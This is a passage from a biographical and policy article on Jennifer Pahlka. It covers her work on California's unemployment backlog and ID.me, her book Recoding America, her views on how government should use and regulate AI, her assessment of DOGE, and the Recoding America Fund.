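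EDD was already planning a new computer system, in a typical example of the project model. Officials had spent three years gathering requirements but had not chosen a contractor or written any code. Richardson and Pahlka advised EDD to send the project's staff back to their previous jobs and start again once the backlog was gone, replacing the most important parts piece by piece.

### The pause and ID.me

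The quickest way to cut manual work was to replace EDD's identity checks. The state described the problem to 16 companies, received 14 proposals and chose ID.me. Applicants upload identity documents and a photo of themselves when they apply, and ID.me's software compares these with several data sources. EDD would no longer have to write to people and wait for photocopies.

The team expected ID.me to raise the share of claims that went through automatically from about 60 to 91 percent. At August's volume, that would still have left more than 5,000 manual claims a day, over twice EDD's record. The team's longer-term target was 94 percent, which would leave 3,622 manual claims a day. The team wrote that this was within EDD's capacity, but its own figures show that EDD had never come close to processing that many. The plan could work only if experienced staff became much more productive or fewer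 people applied.

In the meantime, EDD stopped taking new online applications for two weeks from 19 September. People who wanted to apply left their contact details, and EDD promised to invite them back on 5 October and backdate their claims. Existing claimants could continue as usual. Richardson and Pahlka (2020) explained in *Recommendations to Set Path for Reform at the Employment Development Department*, a shorter public version of their report, that without the pause, four in ten new applicants would join the manual queue and might wait months.

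During the pause, the state turned away people who had just lost their jobs. In *EDD Announces Reset in Response to Strike Team Recommendations* (2020), the Employment Development Department said that eligible claimants would still get their first payment within 21 days, as if they had applied during the pause. That was a reasonable answer as long as ID.me was ready on time, and it began work on 6 October. But six in ten applicants would have gone through automatically anyway, so they faced the uncertainty of the pause mostly for the benefit of the other four.

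EDD and the team disagreed most sharply about the weeks before the pause. The team had asked EDD to switch off some of the least useful identity flags until ID.me was running, but EDD held back because it thought a surge in applications probably meant more fraud. Richardson and Pahlka wrote that the delay sent hundreds of thousands of claims to manual review at the end of August, and criticised a culture in which fear of fraud overrode everything else.

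EDD had some reason for its fear. On 31 August and 1 September, applications to a federal programme for the self-employed and others not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance reached almost 120,000 a day. EDD's leaders asked for help, and the state's cybersecurity centre sent forensic specialists. Richardson and Pahlka also warned that organised criminals might be defrauding California on a large scale, though Newsom had not asked them to investigate fraud.

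### What followed

EDD's director, Sharon Hilliard, accepted all the recommendations. In a letter to the governor, the Employment Development Department (2020) promised to clear the backlog by 27 January 2021 and estimated that without the changes the work would have lasted well into July. In the summer of 2020, EDD had told lawmakers that it would finish by the end of September, according to KQED's *State Report Asks for Reforms*.

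During the two-week pause, staff worked through 246,000 cases from the backlog, though that did not necessarily mean paying them. At its largest, the backlog consisted of as many as 1.6 million people. About 600,000 had waited more than 21 days for EDD to process a new claim, and roughly a million had received at least one payment before a problem stopped the rest.

On ID.me's first day, EDD processed 64 percent of applications automatically, barely more than before. Later in October the figure reached 85 percent, close to the 91 percent the team had predicted. This was the clearest sign that their diagnosis was right.

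Critics worried that some applicants would be left out. Jennifer Kwart, a spokeswoman for Assembly member David Chiu, told Route Fifty that Chiu had confidence in the strike team, but that disabled people, non-native English speakers and people with only a phone still had difficulty applying. The team had found the same problems. EDD's website did not work with modern screen readers, and its first tool for uploading documents did not work on phones. EDD said it was already adapting the upload tool for phones and fixing the accessibility faults.

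There was also doubt about how much fraud ID.me would prevent. EDD advertised it as a way to stop scammers before they got into the system. Waldo Jaquith, who led US Digital Response's work on unemployment insurance, said that automated checks seemed at least as good as employees at catching fraud, but that states were buying them to reduce backlogs. That October, EDD froze 350,000 benefit cards over suspected fraud, and legitimate claimants whose cards were frozen had to sort it out with the bank or EDD.

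In January 2021 the California State Auditor reported that EDD had paid about $10.4 billion in 2020 on claims that it later thought might be fraudulent. This fits the strike team's finding that the manual checks were missing organised fraud. It also shows that the number of impostors EDD had caught, 804, was a poor measure of the amount of fraud in the system.

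## Recoding America, the think-tank fellowships and the Recoding America Fund

Three years after the EDD review, *Recoding America* (Pahlka, 2023) set out a general account of why public services fail. Legislators and senior officials try to settle everything in advance, and the plan passes down through agencies and contractors to the people who build the service. Software engineers call this approach "waterfall" because it runs in only one direction. The people building the service are the first to see what doesn't work, but they have no authority to change it. Rules also pile up over the years because people rarely remove them. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, for example, had nine definitions of a "group" of doctors.

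Pahlka wanted the team that builds a service to adjust the details as it learns, within the aims set by elected politicians. She thought the team should launch the service once it can handle about 85 percent of cases, give the rest to human staff, and automate more cases later. One of her examples was the government's site for free COVID tests, which limited how many each address could order. Postal records listed some divided buildings as a single address, so one tenant's order could stop the neighbours from ordering. The team added a short appeal form for staff to review, and corrected much of the address database as a result.

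The book was well received by people who make or write about policy. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Book I Wish Every Policymaker Would Read* (2023), Klein called it one of the best policy books he had read, and NPR put it on its list of the year's best. Mills was less persuaded in *‘Recoding America’ Review*, in the Wall Street Journal. He thought politics was a bigger obstacle than red tape, and was puzzled that a book about the digital age mentioned artificial intelligence only twice, both times to dismiss it. Pahlka has since moved towards his view on both points.

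Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell in November 2024, agreed with much of it but argued that when a service works for 90 percent of people, the other 10 percent probably have something in common, and governments have seldom gone back to fix it for them. The COVID site supports both women's views, since the people it turned away were disproportionately poor, as Pahlka acknowledged, but the team did go back for them. Tushnet wanted oversight of whether a service works and enough flexibility to keep improving it for the remaining 10 percent. That requires continued funding for the team after launch, as in the product model Pahlka favours.

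### Niskanen and the Federation of American Scientists

By 10 January 2024, Pahlka was a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank that campaigns for policy changes, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which works on science and technology policy. Her FAS profile lists her Senate testimony from that day, as well as work on how to fund and assess agencies and on a tool for supply-chain problems.

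For Niskanen she wrote a reform agenda with Andrew Greenway, who had co-written a similar report for Britain's new government. Pahlka and Greenway (2024), in *The How We Need Now*, addressed the incoming Trump administration and Congress, though they meant the agenda to suit either party. They had four priorities:

- hire the right people and fire the wrong ones
- cut procedure
- invest in digital infrastructure
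- find out what a policy does in practice, and correct it

They were bluntest about money, writing that agencies, the White House and contractors all pretend to know years ahead what a complicated project will cost, and that Congress more or less pretends to believe them. One colleague was reprimanded for submitting a three-year budget rounded to the nearest dollar.

Their most detailed example was Britain's Universal Credit, which merged six benefits into one. It had spent £425 million in three years without delivering a working service to a single claimant. A new team of about 15 people, including policy, software and front-line staff, began again with 100 claimants in a small part of south London. Within weeks they found problems with the definition of a "couple". They showed the minister a video of two claimants for whom the policy made no sense, and he changed it on the spot. Universal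 Credit now serves more than five million households.

Pahlka and Greenway called this a rare success, so it shows that a failing programme can recover, but not how often this happens. The success depended on British ministers' power to pass secondary legislation, which let the team experiment legally in one district. American agencies usually need a much longer public process to change a rule. Tushnet had noticed a related gap in the book, which proposed no laws expressly allowing regulators to simplify or remove old rules.

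### From digital services to AI

Pahlka came to AI policy through the government's own use of the technology. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began drafting instructions for agencies. Pahlka later told ChinaTalk that she and Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, wrote to OMB to warn that safeguards that sounded sensible could become insurmountable obstacles in a cautious bureaucracy.

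In January 2024 she argued more broadly, in testimony to the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee, that the effect of AI on public services would depend mainly on whether agencies had the skill to use it, more than on how tightly the government constrained it. Agencies could still produce the harms that cautious people feared even under tight constraints, or miss the benefits even if they rushed in. She left the constraints themselves to AI safety experts, who she said were better suited to discuss them. Her subject is how government uses AI in its own work, and she has mostly kept out of arguments about regulating the companies that build it.

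Pahlka told the senators that much of the existing system was not worth protecting. One in six SNAP eligibility decisions was wrong in substance, and the rate was 44 percent with procedural errors included. These figures are a good reason not to assume that leaving the system alone is the safe choice. They do not show that AI would make fewer mistakes, and Pahlka acknowledged that badly used AI could make matters worse.

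Buying AI would also be difficult. Jez Humble, an early recruit to 18F, once spent over two hours trying to buy cloud computing, which lets a customer rent computer capacity and pay only for what it uses. The contracting officer wanted to know how much he would use. Humble explained that the advantage of the cloud was not having to know in advance. The officer replied that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Pahlka argued that AI fits this kind of purchase even less well because its performance can change after the sale. A medical system developed with one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another, so somebody has to keep testing it.

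She also wanted agencies to secure the rights to their own data, which contractors sometimes made hard to access, and to hire faster. Technologists who were ready to join often waited nine months or more. For 90 percent of openly advertised federal jobs, agencies screened applicants only by having a generalist review their CVs and asking them to rate their own skills.

### The cascade of rigidity

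*Recoding America* described how flexible instructions become rigid as they pass down a hierarchy. Pahlka (2024) later applied this idea to the new AI rules in *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity*, an essay of 24 September 2024.

Her prime example was the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), a law on protecting government software and data. It lists about 300 security measures, from which a competent team is supposed to choose the ones its project needs. But several layers of managers must approve the launch, and most of them cannot judge whether the team chose well. Compliance officers may be blamed for accepting a shorter list if something goes wrong, so they protect themselves by insisting on all 300. Implementing every measure can add months or years and takes time away from testing. Pahlka concluded that the law was fine as written, but that agencies applied it in a way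 that made their software less secure.

She expected the same to happen with AI. The executive order called for public consultation, studies of the effects on different groups, a way to appeal AI decisions and a right to opt out. These requirements sounded reasonable to her, but the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s and could not sensibly offer the public an opt-out for each envelope. Consultation might work like formal rulemaking, which takes four years on average, according to GAO. The studies would need data that agencies often lacked, partly because of earlier privacy and paperwork laws. Researchers reviewed 25 agencies' plans under a previous order on racial equity and found that 21 reported serious data problems.

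Pahlka had one example of the cascade already affecting AI. An official in charge of a health data programme told researchers that certain programs sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic statistics, but someone corrected the mistake. OMB also revised its draft to make clear that negative public comments need not end a project, though Pahlka doubted that this would reassure cautious officials much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before her forecast could be tested. FISMA remains her best evidence, because agencies have worked under it for years.

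"We need constraints on the use of AI," she wrote, and she thought loosening them too far was neither practical nor desirable. But she complained that officials were like people who argue about a car's safety features and neglect to teach anyone to drive. The order had come with a campaign to hire AI specialists, which she thought was falling short because many agencies did not know what they would use AI for. At EDD, a colleague had told her that nobody understood the whole computer system, though a handful of people understood individual parts.

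### 7,119 pages

Pahlka's favourite example of what AI might do comes from New Jersey. During the pandemic, legislators called in the state's labour commissioner, Rob Asaro-Angelo, to explain the backlog of unemployment claims. He brought boxes containing 7,119 pages of active regulations. Pahlka told Kwon that when the legislators kept shouting, Asaro-Angelo kept pointing at the boxes and saying that nobody could expand a programme quickly under that many rules.

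A large language model can read all those pages, find overlaps and draft a much shorter set. Pahlka does not know how long the right version would be, but she told ChinaTalk that it was certainly more than 20 pages and needed to be far fewer than 7,000. People still have to pass the new law and put the new policy into force, and she now regards the political system as the real limit. A short draft would at least give politicians something definite to accept or refuse, which in her view they have never had.

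She had warned the Senate against an easier use of AI, in which agencies keep all the rules and use software to navigate them. Algorithms might then interact at a level of complexity that no human could follow, which she said would be convenient in the short term but very dangerous in the long term.

San Francisco has tried a modest version of the idea. Its municipal code runs to 16 million words, and Pahlka told Big Think that language models had helped count the city's boards and commissions and the reports the code required. Finding and counting these is far easier than deciding which rules to drop.

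Pahlka usually presents the New Jersey figure of more than 7,000 pages as state regulations, but in the Big Think interview she described the pages as federal rules. The difference matters because a state legislature can repeal only its own rules.

Pahlka once thought that showing people how foolish a rule was would be enough to get rid of it. She now says that every such rule has a constituency, often a business that depends on it. Legislators may also have agreed on detailed procedures because they could not agree on a goal. For example, one might want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms, while another wants it to hold down costs. With a shorter rulebook, they would have to choose between those goals.

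### Her position in 2026 and the case for firm safeguards

In her 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Pahlka said she expected fear of AI to fade and was much more worried about the rules governments adopt in the meantime. She objected to a New York law that, as she described it, bars the state from changing a public servant's job because of AI. She also complained that agencies were still paying contractors on terms set before AI made software much cheaper to write, and predicted it would take decades for government to pay less.

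Tushnet's objection to the book is one reason to keep firm safeguards. She was not writing about AI, but her missing 10 percent would be harder to notice if a model made the decisions. The model could reject the same kind of applicant thousands of times, and studies of its effects on different groups are one way to detect this. Pahlka's hospital example also supports keeping safeguards, because a system that worked in one place may fail in the next.

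Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, agrees with Pahlka about much of what is wrong with government but puts more weight on intent. At a Harvard panel with her, summarised by Geyiktepe, he said that the burdens of claiming benefits are often strategic, a way of making policy by other means. If he is right, giving officials more discretion is risky when they want fewer people to get benefits, and a fixed right of appeal protects claimants from them. In *The Department of Now*, Moynihan (2026) has since proposed a federal department that would build digital platforms and oversee important contracts while answering to Congress and the public.

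Pahlka accepts part of this. She thinks the people who wrote Medicaid's work requirements deliberately made the health programme harder to use, and that voters will have to reject such measures. But she attributes most bad procedure to neglect. Her argument against heavy safeguards is convincing for machines that read envelopes, but much less so for machines that decide who gets a benefit, because a person wrongly refused needs some way to challenge the decision.

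### Judging DOGE

Pahlka had mixed views of DOGE, which took over the unit she had helped to found. In mid-February 2025 she told Kwon that DOGE was right that government needed its own technical staff and relied far too much on contractors. She also thought better technology could reduce waste and fraud. But she saw "very indiscriminate cuts" and little concern for people who depended on benefits, and she distinguished between improving an IT system and illegally stopping payments that Congress had approved. She called this "irresponsible transformation" and said governments invited it by failing to reform responsibly and fast enough. Masters of Scale's *Musk’s DOGE agency and the real need to declutter government* also described her as impatient with fellow Democrats for their lack of urgency.

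In late 2025 Pahlka told Big Think that DOGE "ate dessert first" by doing the easy part, cutting staff, and leaving in place the rules that slowed their work. Some DOGE recruits had told her they had read her book, though she doubted that Elon Musk had. She did not want to condone anything illegal, but she thought government needed more clearing out, done more thoughtfully, before anyone could rebuild it.

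Critics of DOGE see less to salvage. Democrats on a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated in July 2025 that it had wasted $21 billion. Federal workers and their allies said it was damaging the government, and tens of thousands of people had left. Moynihan told the Harvard panel that politicisation and insecure jobs were putting young people off public service. This is awkward for Pahlka, who regards a capable workforce as the foundation of everything else, because a willingness to attempt bold reform is of limited use if good people leave and others don't want to replace them.

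### The Recoding America Fund

On her book tour, people kept telling Pahlka that she had ideas without a constituency. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps donors start new programmes, suggested raising money to create one. The Recoding America Fund launched in October 2025 with a $120 million target and a six-year lifespan. Its chief executive, Anne Healy, said in FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government efficiency* that the time limit was meant to impose discipline and to show that the founders were not building an empire. Healy is an economist who used to work at the US Agency for International Development. Pahlka sits on the board.

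The fund has four aims, which closely follow the agenda she wrote with Greenway. It wants governments to attract and keep good people, have them do the right work, give them technology that suits the job, and test policies and adjust them along the way. It makes grants to organisations that help governments do these things, and gives some help directly, mostly to states at first.

The Recoding America Fund's early backers included Arnold Ventures, Alta Futures and the Packard Foundation. The Packard Foundation's *Digital Harbor Foundation Inc* records two grants for the fund in 2025, $150,000 for planning and $500,000 for the fund itself. By May 2026 the fund had raised just under $40 million, a third of its target, and Pahlka expected to spend the next couple of years raising the rest. The full amount would let the fund spend about $20 million a year. That is tiny compared with federal IT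 spending alone, so the fund has to work by changing how governments spend their own money.

Pahlka wants supporters from the progressive left to the MAGA right, and the fund hired accordingly. Robert Gordon, who leads its work with states, was an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services. Victoria Houed worked on AI policy in Biden's Commerce Department, and Laurent Crenshaw spent a decade as a senior aide to House Republicans. The policy director, Lauren Lombardo, came from the House oversight committee and had been a fellow for Republican Senator Ben Sasse. Dean Ball, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, joined the advisory council.

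This may help explain why the fund is tactful about DOGE. Pahlka's launch announcement credited DOGE with widening people's sense of how fast and how far government could change, and Healy declined to discuss it. The fund needs votes from both parties, so it has good reason to avoid arguing about DOGE. But its reticence leaves it unclear how the fund would respond if a government it was helping began making cuts like DOGE's.

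Michael Leahy, Maryland's former chief information officer, welcomed the fund but wanted to hear more about which problems it would tackle and how. He pointed out that people disagree about who the "right" people are and what the "right" work is. Gordon answered that the details would depend on each governor's priorities, and asked people to judge the fund by its work, which was then in its second week.

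North Carolina's legislature has since decided that the state's civil service system was no longer fit for purpose and asked the state's human resources director to propose a complete replacement. The fund has supported fellows to help think through the replacement. Pahlka would like other states to copy the result and regards the work as practice for federal civil service reform. In the spring of 2026, she described the redesign as still in progress.

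### Present roles

The dates below show when a source most recently listed Pahlka in each role.

- **Recoding America Fund:** founder (May 2026) and board member (October 2025).
- **Niskanen Center:** senior fellow (2026), according to Ford School of Public Policy's *Rebuilding state capacity for inclusive economic transformation*.
- **Federation of American Scientists:** senior fellow (August 2026), on its own profile page.
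- **Volcker Alliance:** board member (August 2025), according to the biography on her book's website. The alliance works to improve public service.
- **Abundance Network:** adviser (August 2025), according to the same biography.
- **Stanford's RegLab:** fellow, on the lab's own page (undated).
- ***Eating Policy*:** author of the newsletter (October 2025), where she announced the fund, as Statecraft reported.
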